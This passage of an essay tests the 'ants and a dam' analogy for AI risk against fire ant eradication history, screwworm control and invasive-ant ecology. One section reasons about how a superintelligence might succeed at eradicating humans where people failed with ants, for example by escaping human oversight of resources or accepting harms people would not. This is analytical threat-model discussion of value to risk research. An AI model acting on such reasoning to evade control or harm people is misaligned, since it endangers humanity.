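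The studies at Guri and Balbina all started after the flood, so they had to use islands or mainland forest as a stand-in for the original conditions. Lopes had data from before, during and after the filling of the reservoir at the Santo Antônio dam on Brazil's Madeira River. Field teams sampled leaf litter there in ten rounds between 2011 and 2014 and collected 37,969 ants from 206 species. They couldn't collect litter from under the lake, so the later samples only show how ants fared near the water and can't show what happened to the flooded nests.

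Lopes measured species turnover, or how much species replaced one another between sampling rounds. It averaged 50.3% before the filling, 44.8% during it and 49.3% afterward, with a low of 38.2% while the water was rising. Lopes attributes the dip to the filling and the recovery to the ants' resilience. Turnover didn't differ significantly with distance from the river, which Lopes takes as further evidence that the filling was the cause. But an unusually wet or dry year could also have affected all the plots alike, and the study had no comparison site far from the dam.

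In this recovery, the rate at which species replaced one another returned to its earlier level, but the original set of species did not return. Over the four years, the mix of species shifted significantly in one direction instead of fluctuating around its starting point.

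## The failed United States campaigns to eradicate imported fire ants

Federal and state governments spent about $131 million over 18 years trying to eradicate imported fire ants from the American South. By the end, the ants occupied roughly five times as much land as they had near the start. The campaigns don't directly test the dam analogy, because they were meant to kill ants and the Guri dam was not. But they help explain why ants are still everywhere, which may be because people left them alone or because people were unable to get rid of them.

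### From Mobile to 26 million acres

Two species of fire ant from South America entered the United States at the port of Mobile, Alabama, probably in soil used as ballast in cargo ships. *Imported Fire Ants*, from the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), dates the arrival of the black species to about 1918 and the red species, *Solenopsis invicta*, to the late 1930s. The red species spread much further and causes most of the trouble. Both build mounds and sting anyone who disturbs them.

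The ants spread slowly at first. *History of the Imported Fire Ant in the Southeast* (Allen, 1958) cites a study that divides the invasion into three periods. Until about 1932 the ants advanced less than a mile a year and held 200,000 or 300,000 acres around Mobile. By 1950 they held two or three million acres, and by 1958 between 20 and 30 million. They spread faster than they could have on their own because cars, trains and shipments of soil and nursery plants had started new infestations far from Mobile, and these were now growing too.

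Local control efforts began in 1937, when Alabama's agriculture department and the Public Works Administration treated part of one county and soon gave up. Mississippi set aside $15,000 for a control project in 1948 but soon abandoned it. In 1949, Alabama gave landowners the insecticide chlordane until that became too expensive.

Congress funded a federal eradication program in 1957. Allen, a state wildlife biologist in Alabama, wrote that agriculture officials, large landowners, cattlemen and insecticide interests had pressured Congress into paying to remove a nuisance. An entomologist whom Alabama sent to Argentina found that people there considered the ant beneficial because it ate harmful insects. In a federal survey from May 1958, only two states listed the ant among their twenty most important insects, and neither ranked it near the top.

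Allen had a stake in the dispute, since his department was fighting the program. But the USDA later conceded much of his point about farming. Under Secretary J. Phil Campbell told a congressional hearing that the fire ant was "really a people pest" and that he wasn't there to justify eradication by farm losses (House Committee on Agriculture, *Fire Ant Eradication Program*, 1975). Campbell said thousands of Americans sought medical attention for stings each year, and that some land had 5 million fire ants per acre.

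### Poisons that stayed in the ground

From 1957 the program spread granules of heptachlor and dieldrin, two chlorinated insecticides that break down very slowly. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) reported that they stayed lethal to invading fire ants for three to five years or longer, so a queen that landed on treated ground a year later could still die there. The persistent residue was also harmful to other life there. Animals that swallow heptachlor convert it into an even more poisonous compound.

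The plan was to treat all infested land, whatever its ownership or use. The program then cut this back to fields and pastures, with spot treatment in woods. In October 1958 Alabama's committee changed the rules again, letting farmers pay a dollar an acre, spread free insecticide themselves or treat a third of their open land at their own expense. Farmers had to sign a statement releasing the agriculture department from responsibility for any damage. Allen objected that the department's own technicians hadn't managed to apply these chemicals "without widespread damage to wildlife and domestic animals". He concluded that this was no longer an eradication program.

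The budget supports his claim. At Alabama's cost of about $3 an acre, treating 26 million acres once would have cost about $78 million. In fiscal 1959 the federal government and the states together spent about $4.7 million. At that rate, one treatment would have taken more than 16 years, even if the ants had not spread.

Sources disagree about what Congress wanted. *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) says the original objective was to control the ant and contain it within its existing range. Sports Illustrated, writing much closer to the event, says the money was for "eradication". The program failed by either standard, because the ants spread beyond their 1957 range.

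### The mirex years

In 1962 the program switched from poisoning the soil to using a bait that contained mirex. Planes scattered the bait, which was soybean oil and mirex on small grains of plant material. Foraging workers carried it home and fed it to the rest of the colony, including the queen. Once the queen dies, the colony can't replace its workers and dies out.

This only works with a slow poison, since a fast one kills the foragers before they share it. USDA scientists wanted a chemical that killed fewer than 15% of ants after one day but more than 85% after 14 days. It had to do this over at least a tenfold range of doses, because ants dilute food as they pass it on. The scientists tested 7,110 chemicals and preparations between 1958 and 1981, according to *The Development of Toxic Baits* (Williams, 1983). Only two had become commercial baits. Mirex was the only one with a delayed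 effect over a hundredfold range of doses.

The early trials went very well. *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* (Banks, Lofgren and colleagues, 1964) describes a 960-acre site treated from the air. The team counted 750 colonies on 33 observation plots before the treatment and only one colony eight months after it.

Results across the South were much worse. Campbell's department gave the committee a table of acres treated and money spent, which adds up to 129 million acres between fiscal 1958 and 1975. Many of these must be the same land treated more than once. The federal government spent about $77 million and the states about $54.5 million, counting estimates for the last year. Over the same period the infested area kept growing:

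| Year | Infested land in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 200,000 to 300,000 acres |
| 1950 | 2 to 3 million acres |
| 1959 | 26 million acres |
| 1975 | 133 million acres |
| Recent | more than 367 million acres |

The 1975 figure is about the area of France. The first two rows come from Allen, the next two from the House hearing and the last from the University of Tennessee. The figures measure the area where fire ants live, not how many there are, so the program may have reduced ant numbers in treated places for a while without shrinking the total area.

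As early as 1965, the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, pointed out that the infested area had grown by a net 11 million acres despite $24.7 million in spending. Two years later, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that eradication was not technically or biologically feasible, and that it would be a bad idea even if it were possible.

The USDA tried to prove the Academy wrong. It chose 2 million acres in Georgia, treated the land three times, and announced by 1969 that the ants there were gone. By 1971, according to Campbell, the state had pushed fire ants back into its southwestern corner. Then the program cut mirex to one treatment a year, and the ants came back and covered more of Georgia than before.

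Campbell blamed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for that restriction. John Quarles, the EPA's deputy administrator, replied that the USDA had proposed it. Campbell admitted that his department had switched to one treatment, but "under duress", fearing that the alternative was no mirex at all. The Environmental Defense Fund had sued to stop the program in August 1970, and in 1972 the EPA banned aerial spraying in coastal counties.

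The USDA decided that one treatment a year wasted public money and suspended its part of the program at the end of June 1975. The EPA cancelled mirex's registration in 1978. Williams writes that the program had treated over 140 million acres with mirex by then.

### Why the ants came back

The House hearing includes an explanation of how fire ants escape bait. Winged males and females leave their mounds and mate in the air, and the queens land one to 12 miles away. For the next 15 to 18 days, while a queen lays her first eggs underground, she has no workers collecting food. Mirex bait lasts only two or three days, so a queen who lands shortly before a plane drops it is safe. In many areas, some queens are mating almost all year round.

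That was Campbell's reason for insisting on three treatments within 10 to 15 months. You can work out roughly what they might have achieved from the trial by Banks and colleagues, which found an average of 23 colonies per plot. Suppose a plot was about an acre and all 133 million infested acres were that crowded, which is surely too high. There would be about 3 billion colonies. If one in 750 survived each treatment, this is how many would be left:

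3 billion → 4 million → 5,400 → 7

With only seven colonies left, a cleanup crew could finish the eradication. But the calculation assumes that a colony that survives one treatment is no more likely than any other to survive the next. A surviving colony may be in a spot that planes always miss, such as a strip along a creek where pilots have to shut off the bait, and it would then escape the second and third treatments too.

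Eradication also requires treating all the land at about the same time. Between 1970 and 1975 the program covered 11 to 14.5 million acres a year, or roughly a tenth of the infested area. Queens from the other nine-tenths could fly in or arrive on a truck. Campbell said it was impossible to get every state legislature to provide its share of the money at once, and some weren't interested until the ants had become a serious problem in their own state.

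*Imported Fire Ant History*, from the extension service network, adds that the campaigns failed because the bait also killed native ants. Native ants eat newly mated fire ant queens (USDA-ARS 2010), so killing them left fewer predators to attack the next queens that landed. Campbell told the committee that a single treatment "will spread the fire ant rather than reduce it". The loss of native ants could explain that spread, but his maps of Georgia can't show whether the cause was this loss or ordinary reinvasion by neighboring colonies.

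Harm to other animals was the program's biggest political problem. A single particle of mirex bait killed or paralyzed 84% of the blue crabs exposed to it in one EPA laboratory test and 50% in another. Mirex was toxic to juvenile shrimp at 0.01 parts per billion in seawater. Tests also found mirex in 87% of 77 beef fat samples, and it appeared to cause cancer in mice and rats.

USDA officials answered that they had spread mirex over some 130 million acres without seeing harm to crabs or shrimp in the wild. But deaths could have been missed because, as the EPA pointed out, young crabs are tiny, may take weeks to die and are easy for predators or tides to remove. The EPA's own field study found mirex in all the classes of animals it sampled, though it wasn't designed to detect deaths. So mirex reached the estuaries, but how many animals it killed there is unknown.

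A bigger program might have worked. Campbell estimated that treating everything three times would cost about $266 million, twice what the governments had already spent, and called fire ants the easiest eradication he knew of. Quarles thought it might cost half a billion dollars. He also said that a serious attempt would have to include woods and marine areas, which meant dropping poison in the places that worried the EPA most. The country never tried it, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

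Since the use of mirex ended, the aim has mostly been to live with the ants. Newer baits can clear a pasture or a yard for a while, and USDA researchers have combined baits with the fire ant's natural enemies to keep its numbers down over larger areas. The federal government still restricts shipments that could carry fire ants. APHIS's *2025 Annual Report Field Crop and Rangeland Ecosystem Pests* mentions regular meetings with state officials and the nursery industry about changing those rules.

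### Small infestations and a parasitic fly

People have sometimes succeeded against fire ants on a small scale. Texas A&M (2015) knew of no documented case of a successful imported fire ant eradication program, but reported that treating isolated spots had kept some counties off the federal quarantine list. An isolated spot has no infested land nearby from which new queens can arrive. The cleared part of Georgia was probably not isolated in this way, since fire ants eventually moved in from the southwest.

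The USDA had much more success with the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) dates the fly's eradication from the United States to 1966.

The method was to release enormous numbers of sterile male flies. A wild female who mates with one produces no viable offspring. If sterile males compete on equal terms with wild ones, the share of matings that fail is:

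sterile males / (sterile males + wild males)

If sterile males outnumber wild ones nine to one, 90% of matings fail. A population that would otherwise have stayed level then shrinks to a tenth of its size in the next generation. If the same number of sterile males is released again, they outnumber the wild ones 90 to 1, and about 99% of matings fail. After a third round, about one fly would be left for every 7 million in the original population. The technique gets more effective as the pest gets rarer, and the sterile males find the remaining females themselves. Treating an acre with bait costs the same whether it has one colony or fifty, so the cost per colony rises as the ants get rarer.

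Reinvasion was still a problem. The United States recorded 95,000 screwworm cases in 1972, six years after the official eradication (Charles, 2026, *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*), probably because flies kept coming in from Mexico. The United States then worked with its partners to push the screwworm south through Mexico and Central America, which gave it a very wide buffer.

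That buffer has failed. Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak in 2023, and the fly spread north through every Central American country and into Mexico. By October 2026 the region had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organized crime. The first case of the current US outbreak was confirmed on 3 June 2026, and there were more than 100 in November alone. A plant in Texas that can release 300 million sterile flies a week is due to open in April 2027.

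There have been at most a few hundred cases, far fewer than in 1972, and the sterile flies may well work again. But even the screwworm, the best example of people removing an insect from a continent-sized area, did not go extinct. It survived outside the cleared region and came back when the barrier weakened.

### Australia's attempt

Australia is still trying to eradicate the red imported fire ant under a national program. In October 2026, the discovery of a nest in a logistics warehouse set off a biosecurity response (The Queenslander, *‘Super pest’ fire ant nest found in logistics warehouse*, 2026). In November, authorities announced a taskforce for western Sydney, where an infestation was wider than they had thought. The colonies there have several queens, which makes them bigger and harder to eradicate (The Queenslander, *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced*, 2026),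 and killing one queen doesn't destroy such a colony.

*Eradicate fire ants* (2026), a campaign page by Sydney Knitting Nannas and Friends, says Australia's eradication effort is working and warns that the current national funding arrangements end in June 2027. Campaigners who want the funding renewed have an incentive to give an optimistic account. But Australia has an advantage over the United States in 1957 if it can keep its infestations small and separate enough to surround.

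### Could a more capable agent do better?

The fire ant campaigns suggest an argument against the extinction claim. If people with planes, chemists and a federal budget can't exterminate an insect they hate, why expect a superintelligence to exterminate people? A commenter on a review of Yudkowsky's book in the online magazine The Argument made a similar argument about *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. The commenter wrote that people would love to be rid of it and are nowhere close.

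Another commenter replied that differences in intelligence between people are small, so other things often decide who wins, but that a large enough gap would decide it. I think the fire ant campaigns refute this. The gap between a USDA entomologist and an ant is very large, and the campaigns still failed. The more intelligent side has to find a method that works, and someone has to be able to carry it out.

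A better reply is that the campaign failed because of particular limits on what people could do at the time, which a more capable agent might not have. The screwworm shows how much the method matters. In the same decades, the same department eradicated the screwworm from the country but failed to eradicate the fire ant. It succeeded with the screwworm because someone had found a way to exploit a weakness in that insect, not because people had become smarter. Finding a usable ant bait took years of testing thousands of chemicals on ants in plastic cups. An agent that was much better at chemistry and biology could presumably search faster, or find something better than bait.

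Some of the other limits came from risks that people wouldn't accept. They couldn't poison every creek because they ate the shrimp, and they didn't want mirex in their beef or in their children's bodies. A superintelligence that didn't depend on food or clean water would have less reason to hold back. It also wouldn't need nine state legislatures to approve funding in the same year, unless people had kept it under that kind of control.

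This reply shows only that other agents wouldn't necessarily fail where humans did, not that a superintelligence would have the means to succeed. Some of the difficulty would remain for any agent, which would still have to cover the ground, find the survivors and stop them from spreading back. Anyone who says that an AI could do all this to humanity needs a separate argument about how.

The case is also a problem for critics who find the survival of ants reassuring. Fire ants survived because the attempts to eradicate them weren't effective enough, not because people were kind to them or had no reason to attack. Their survival is little comfort to anyone facing an agent that might be better at eradication.

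However, the hardest part of eradication is killing the last few ants, and the builder in Hawking's analogy has no reason to try. A single surviving queen meant failure for the USDA, but the builder wants the valley and still succeeds if ants turn up somewhere else afterward.

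## Ants spread by trade and native ants in decline

The fire ant that the United States failed to eradicate is one of hundreds of ant species that people have accidentally carried to new countries. These species often thrive around people, which is partly why ants are still everywhere. Many native ant species in those countries are declining. The global ant count can't show this decline because it adds the spreading and declining species together.

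### How ants travel

A tramp ant is a species that people have carried around the world and that thrives in disturbed places, such as gardens and roadsides. According to Antkey, an online guide to introduced ants, most introduced species stay in habitats that people have modified. Only a small subset become invasive, meaning they spread widely and do serious damage.

People rarely ship these ants on purpose. According to *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions*, they travel as single queens or very small colonies in large volumes of cargo, where inspectors' current methods can't find them. Many live in soil and leaf litter, so exported potted plants may carry them. Ants also travel on fruit, according to Bertelsmeier's *Biological invasions*, a commentary on two recent studies.

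In earlier research, Bertelsmeier traced when 36 of these species spread. Smithsonian Magazine reports that their movements matched two peaks of globalization. The first ran from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, and the second began with the boom after the Second World War and hasn't ended.

Wong, Economo and Guenard (2023) assembled more than 146,000 records from 525 regions and found 520 ant species outside their native ranges, about one in 27 described species. *The global spread and invasion capacities of alien ants* (Lee, 2023) reports that 60% of them have naturalized, meaning they live and breed outdoors in their new home. The rest survive only indoors or don't establish at all.

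Other counts of non-native ant species are lower. *Non-native ants are breaking down biogeographic boundaries and homogenizing community assemblages* gives 309, which is very close to 60% of 520, so it probably leaves out species that never established outdoors. *Globalization and the invasion of ants*, an older paper, gives 241, and these already lived in far more countries than the other 12,863 species it covers.

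Wong and colleagues found that two-thirds of the ant species able to naturalize had never turned up in border checks anywhere. Bertelsmeier points out that, in their data, ants that nest in trees make up 36% of the species at the transport stage but only 16% of those established outdoors. This may be because inspectors notice an ant on a branch more easily than one in a bag of soil, or because soil-nesting ants cope better after they arrive.

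Several of the worst species have recently reached Europe. Europe's first mature population of red fire ants was reported from Sicily in 2023, and *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* warns that the species could establish itself in about half of Europe's urban areas, though only 7% of Europe as a whole. *Alien ants spreading through Europe* reports the Asian needle ant in Italy and the little fire ant in Cyprus, France and Spain. Italy has records of more than 20 alien ant species. Some may have died out since, but nobody runs a monitoring program that would show this, and people usually notice a new ant long after it has settled in.

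Invasive fire ants have spread quickly in mainland China. They were first reported there in 2004 and have since reached at least 620 counties or districts, according to *Discovering Native Ant Species*.

### Why some ants form supercolonies

In most ant species, workers attack ants from other nests, even nests of their own species. They recognize strangers by the waxy chemicals that coat an ant's body. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* describes tests of this in South Africa's Western Cape. Argentine ants from different nests there rarely fought, except for those from one nest at Elim, which had a different chemical coat and fought with ants from all the other nests.

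A supercolony is a very large network of nests whose workers do not fight one another. The ants that form them usually have many queens in each nest and often start new nests by budding, in which a queen leaves on foot with a group of workers and settles nearby. She doesn't have to survive alone underground for weeks, as a newly mated fire ant queen does. The old and new nests can continue to exchange workers, queens and brood.

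*The underdog invader* attributes supercolonies to a loss of aggression toward ants from other nests. Without rivals of their own species, the colonies can grow extremely large and take over the local food and nesting sites. A supercolony of big-headed ants in northeastern Australia stretches up to 3,000 kilometers, and one of tawny crazy ants in the southern United States more than 2,000 kilometers.

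The same habits make these ants easy to transport. A shovelful of soil from a nest with hundreds of queens may contain a complete small colony, while one from a nest with a single queen deep underground will probably contain only workers, which die without founding a new colony.

Disturbance may help supercolonies too. *Ritualized aggressive behavior reveals distinct social structures in native and introduced range* compares tawny crazy ants at roadsides in Uruguay with those at sites in Argentina, both within the species' native range. The roadside ants had more queens per nest and were more often peaceful toward neighboring nests. When a flood or other disturbance breaks up a colony, the pieces can all regrow at once if each has a queen and they don't fight. But most of the roadside sites were also next to water, so people may not have caused all of the disturbance. *Chemical Discrimination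 and Aggressiveness via Cuticular Hydrocarbons in a Supercolony-Forming Ant* notes that some native ants form supercolonies as well, so people don't create all of them.

The most striking example is the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* summarizes research that traces its supercolonies around the world to at least seven departures from Argentina. The dominant supercolonies in Europe, Japan and California probably all descend from one of these, and the ants then spread from one invaded region to the next. Workers from the three regions still have similar body chemicals and don't attack each other when researchers bring them together.

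Whether this counts as one supercolony depends on the definition. *Quantification of supercolonial traits in the yellow crazy ant, Anoplolepis gracilipes* uses the word only for a single, geographically separate population, even if its ants would get along with those from another. By that definition, Europe, Japan and California have separate supercolonies. Either way, workers on three continents treat each other as nestmates, and the ants reached all three on human transport.

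Argentine ants are peaceful only within their own supercolony. Where two supercolonies meet, they fight fiercely along a sharp border, according to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*. Workers at the border attack more readily than workers who come from distant places and have never met, because earlier fights have made the border workers more aggressive.

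In the ants-and-dam analogy, the builder harms ants without meaning to, but the analogy doesn't account for species that people help unintentionally. People who shipped plants and fruit around the world greatly helped the Argentine ant in this way, so indifference toward ants doesn't determine whether a particular species gains or loses.

### What happens to the ants already there

Supercolonies reach high densities, which lets them take most of the food and kill other ants. They can also change whole ecosystems. Yellow crazy ants have killed more than 20 million red land crabs on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean.

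*A New (Old), Invasive Ant in the Hardwood Forests* reports a particularly large difference in native ants between invaded and uninvaded forest in North America. Leaf litter from four plots without Asian needle ants contained 1,347 native ants of 25 species, while litter from four plots with them contained 16 native ants of two species.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the needle ant was responsible. Bertelsmeier warns that invasive ants may be more likely to settle in disturbed areas, where native ants were already scarce. In that case, logging or construction would have harmed the native ants before the invader arrived.

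Some studies make this less likely. Zina, Branco and Franco (2020), in *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems*, compared orchards only with other orchards, so people had changed all the sites in a similar way. Native ants foraging in the trees were less diverse and frequent where the Argentine ant was present. On the Pacific islands of New Caledonia, the little fire ant dominates and harms native ants even in undisturbed rainforest, according to *Overview of the Distribution, Habitat Association and Impact of Exotic Ants*.

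Invasive ants don't always hold the territory they take. At Jasper Ridge, a Stanford University nature preserve in California, researchers and volunteers have surveyed ants since 1993. They visit an average of 288 sites twice a year, look for ants within 20 meters and record the species they find. Nate Sanders, who led the survey in the late 1990s, recalls that Argentine ants seemed to be "marching across the preserve, taking out native ants along the way."

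Kubota reports in *Stanford survey suggests climate change has reduced the presence of invasive Argentine* that the area with Argentine ants shrank by 30% in the fall surveys and 27% in the spring surveys between 1994 and 2020. The area with the native winter ant grew by 70% in the spring surveys. Two other native species occupied less area in at least one season, and two stayed about the same.

Winter ants can fight back with a secretion that kills Argentine ants, as undergraduates discovered during a course. Deborah Gordon, the biologist who started the survey, doubts that the secretion is a major reason for the Argentine ants' retreat. In the team's statistical model, the main factors are changes in rainfall and summer heat, and the retreat followed an extreme drought from 2012 to 2015. Argentine ants need water and often get it from around people's houses, so they lose a second source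 of water if a drought also stops people from watering their gardens.

The survey maps where each species lives but doesn't count ants, so it can't show how far their numbers fell. A run of wet years could also bring the Argentine ants back. Still, anyone who had extended the survey's trend in 2000 would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

### Three thousand years of ants in Fiji

*Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, by Cong Liu and colleagues, found that 79% of Fiji's endemic ant species, those that live nowhere else, are in decline. The study covers a much longer period than any survey. There are no counts of Fiji's ants from a thousand years ago, so the team inferred each species' history from its DNA.

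The team sequenced more than 4,100 museum specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay. Of these species, 88 live only in Fiji and 16 arrived after European colonization. The other 40 or so presumably also live elsewhere in the Pacific. DNA breaks down in stored specimens, so the team used a method that works with short fragments. The specimens are recent, collected over decades of fieldwork, so everything the study shows about the distant past comes from the DNA of modern ants.

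This works because a population's size leaves traces in its genes. Take two copies of the same gene from two different animals. In a small population, they probably descend from a shared ancestor not long ago. In a large one, you would have to go much further back to find that ancestor, and both copies have had more time to pick up mutations. For animals that carry two copies of each gene and mate at random, the expected difference is:

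differences per DNA letter ≈ 4 × population size × mutation rate

Suppose the mutation rate is 5.27 per billion letters per generation, an estimate for honeybees, and two copies differ at one letter in every thousand. The population size then comes out at about 47,000. If they differ at two letters in every thousand, it is about 95,000. (Male ants have only one copy of each gene, so the multiplier for ants is a bit lower than 4.)

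That gives a single average size. To see change over time, geneticists look at how common each mutation is. A shrinking population loses its rare mutations first, leaving mostly common ones, while a growing population accumulates unusually many rare, recent ones. Geneticists then use computer models to find the population history that best explains the mix.

In Fiji, the models suggest that most endemic ants began to decline after people arrived about 3,000 years ago, and that the decline sped up in the last 300 years. Recent arrivals expanded, and Beckwith explains in *Revealed* that the widespread Pacific species in general did too. The endemics live mostly in intact forest at high elevations, while the expanding species do especially well in disturbed lowlands.

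Of the traits the team examined, sensitivity to habitat disturbance was most closely linked to decline. The few endemics that aren't declining tend to be the ones that best tolerate farmland and towns, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. The ants in decline are therefore the ones that need the kind of forest people clear, not all ants native to Fiji.

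The exact cause can't be identified from the study. Evan Economo, one of its senior researchers, thinks the introduced ants are probably part of it, along with other pressures. These would be hard to separate, because clearing a forest removes habitat for native ants and creates it for introduced ones. If Economo is right, people have incidentally harmed some of Fiji's native ants by bringing in competitors with their cargo. Hawking's anthill analogy includes only harm from construction.

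### What genomes can't show

The result means that 79% of the endemic species, or about 70 of the 88, are declining, not that the number of ants has dropped by 79%. Some species may have declined much more than others.

The models estimate effective population size rather than the number of living ants. Effective population size is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. In ants, only queens and the males they mate with pass on genes. A colony with one queen therefore counts as a few individuals, whether it has a hundred workers or a million, so the Fiji results reflect changes in the number of colonies more than changes in the number of ants.

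An October 2026 study of Fijian bees shows how uncertain these methods can be. In *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees*, Edwards, Esquerré and colleagues (2026) estimated that the effective population of one forest bee fell by about 99% in roughly 150 years. The smallest decline within their margins of error is 82%. They used the honeybee's mutation rate because nobody has measured the Fijian species' rate.

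They also had to assume how many generations the bee has per year, and chose six based on a relative in Hawaii. The population declined at every value they tried from one to six, but the estimated dates of the decline changed. The decline coincided closely with the growth of Fiji's human population only at four or six generations a year.

The dates for ants depend on a similar assumption. If ant generations are twice as long as a model assumes, a decline dated to 3,000 years ago began 6,000 years ago, before anyone lived in Fiji. The link to European contact is also weak. The decline sped up about 300 years ago, but Edwards and colleagues date European colonization to 1874.

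Estimates of present population size can be even less reliable. One method gave an effective population of about 2,600 for the bee, and another gave 121. Edwards and colleagues decided not to interpret the second set of estimates. They also dismissed an apparent population increase in the distant past as a likely artifact.

These models also assume that the animals mate freely throughout the population. If a species gets split up among separate mountain forests, the split can look like a fall in numbers in a model's results. Such a split would still be bad for the species, even if its numbers hadn't fallen.

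The main pattern in Fiji is still hard to dismiss. A wrong generation time would shift the dates without turning growth into decline. The team also found expansion in some ants using the same method, so the method doesn't produce declines for everything. However, the expansion of the recent arrivals is weak evidence by itself, because any introduced ant that has become established must have grown from a few founders. The widespread Pacific species are a better comparison.

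Fiji's native bees fit the same pattern. One species is declining and seems to survive mainly in highland forest, with suitable habitat on 1.4 to 2.4% of Fiji's land. Another, which feeds on many kinds of plants, became more numerous after people began changing the land in ancient times.

### Florida's leaf litter

Florida's record is much shorter, but it comes from ants that people collected. Booher, Gotelli and colleagues (2023), in *Six decades of museum collections reveal disruption of native ant assemblages*, combined museum specimens with surveys of leaf litter from 1965 to 2019. They had 18,990 records of 177 species from 6,483 samples, mostly from natural habitats. They adjusted for museums not collecting species in proportion to how common they are.

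The share of introduced species in the samples rose in every part of the state:

| Part of Florida | Introduced share at the start | Introduced share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| South | 43% | 73% |
| Center | 33% | 58% |
| North | 9% | 22% |

In 1965, two of the ten most common ant species were introduced. By the 2010s, six or seven were (the paper gives both figures). Nine of the ten species that increased most were introduced, and nine of the ten that declined most were native. The native species that declined included ants that spread plant seeds and ants that hunt particular prey, such as *Myrmecina americana*, which selectively eats a group of tiny mites.

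Most introduced ants didn't take over, though. Of the 52 introduced species that live on the ground, 28 stayed at low levels without any obvious spread, 15 kept increasing, 5 increased briefly and then leveled off or fell, and 4 decreased.

The team tested whether social behavior helps explain which species rose in the rankings. They collected more than 300 live colonies, marked some workers and put them into other nests of the same species. Most of the introduced ants accepted the strangers, while most of the natives rejected them (Yates 2023, *Large concerns for small ants*). Species that accepted strangers also tended to have risen in the rankings. The final comparison covered only eight native and eight introduced species, so it supports the idea that supercolonies help an invader but can't show how general this is.

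Land clearing alone doesn't seem to explain the invasion. Introduced ants were most common in the most populous counties, but they didn't spread faster where the human population was growing faster. The samples also came mainly from places that still had good leaf litter under trees.

Yates calls the trend a steady decline in native ants, but the study measured shares, and a share can fall without any loss. Across the state, introduced ants went from 27% to 42% of the total. Imagine 100 ants in 1965, with 27 introduced and 73 native. If the introduced ones increased to 53 and every native stayed, the new share would be:

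53 / (53 + 73) ≈ 42%

The Florida figures are compatible with no fall in native ant numbers, but those numbers probably did fall, given how often introduced ants displace natives elsewhere. The figures do show that some native species declined relative to others, since 22 increased their share.

The fire ant is almost missing from these records because it doesn't nest in leaf litter and is uncommon in undisturbed forest. It may also do less harm to other ants than many people think. Booher and colleagues cite an experiment by King and Tschinkel in which fire ants did not suppress the ants living alongside them in disturbed habitat. Most of the species taking over Florida's leaf litter are small, little-known ants, and few people would notice the change without a microscope.

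New species are still arriving. *First Records and Expanding Distribution of a Small Big-Headed Ant, Pheidole parva* describes an ant first photographed in Florida in 2017 and since found across much of the state. But Florida isn't representative of the rest of the country. It is hot, humid and full of imported goods, and cooler states have far fewer introduced ants.

### A canyon in Colorado

Native ants can also replace one another without much help from trade. Robert Gregg and John Browne surveyed the ants of Gregory Canyon, near Boulder, Colorado, in 1957 and 1958. Anna Paraskevopoulos and colleagues surveyed the same sites again in 2021 and 2022, on roughly the same dates. Boulder had grown a great deal, but the canyon was still natural and its land use had hardly changed, so it was a good place to look for effects of climate.

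CU Boulder's *Ants in Colorado are on the move due to climate change* reports that the total number of species had gone up. But 12 species from the first survey had become hard to find, while a few others had spread through the canyon and dominated it. The ant communities in the cool forest on one slope and the dry shrubland on the other had become more alike.

Species that forage across a wide range of temperatures had generally spread, and those that forage across a narrow range had become rare. This pattern fits a warming climate. The species that spread could also be outcompeting the narrow-range species, possibly as an indirect effect of warming.

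But two surveys 60 years apart can't show what happened in between. Ant numbers in the Amazon reserve fell sharply and recovered within a few years, so either Colorado survey could have caught an unusual period. Some of the newly recorded species may have been there in the 1950s but been missed by the two people looking for them. Chance is a less likely explanation for why 12 species are no longer easily found, but more searching could explain part of the increase in the total.

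A critic who only had the species total would conclude that the ants of Gregory Canyon were doing better than ever.

### How many ant species are extinct?

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the ant species that people have driven extinct. Booher and colleagues found no native species that had disappeared from Florida, or even from one of its regions. The Fiji study reports declines, not extinctions. On this evidence, people have greatly harmed many ant species, but it's hard to name one they have driven extinct.

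This is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people are checking. The main global list of threatened species is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Insects make up about 60% of all animal species but only 15% of the animals the IUCN has assessed, according to Edwards and colleagues. Bees get far more public attention than ants, yet only 541 of about 21,000 bee species have an assessment based on enough data. The same share of ants would be around 360 of the roughly 14,000 described species, and the actual number is probably lower.

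To declare a species extinct, someone has to know where it lived and then fail to find it there. Many ant species have so few records that this is nearly impossible. *Revision and Microtomography of the Pheidole knowlesi Group, an Endemic Ant Radiation* reports 187 recognized ant species in Fiji, about 40 of which have no scientific name yet.

Extinctions can also come long after the damage that causes them, which ecologists call an extinction debt. A species may lose most of its habitat, or be displaced by an invader, and survive in small numbers for decades before a bad year kills the last of them. Booher and colleagues think some of Florida's increasingly rare natives could be in this position. Those species may instead stabilize at lower numbers, and 54 years of records aren't enough to tell which will happen.

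The Fiji study couldn't have detected most extinctions, since it needed specimens to sequence. The first monograph on Fiji's ants came out in 1921, almost 3,000 years after people arrived. An ant that lived only in the lowland forests and died out when people first cleared them would have left no museum specimen, so it wouldn't be among the study's 88 endemic species.

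## Legal protection and relocation of red wood ants in Central Europe

Unlike the tiny ants in Florida's leaf litter, red wood ants in Central Europe are hard to overlook, because they build mounds of conifer needles and twigs, often a meter high. They are also legally protected, so a German builder can't simply dig up a mound that is in the way.

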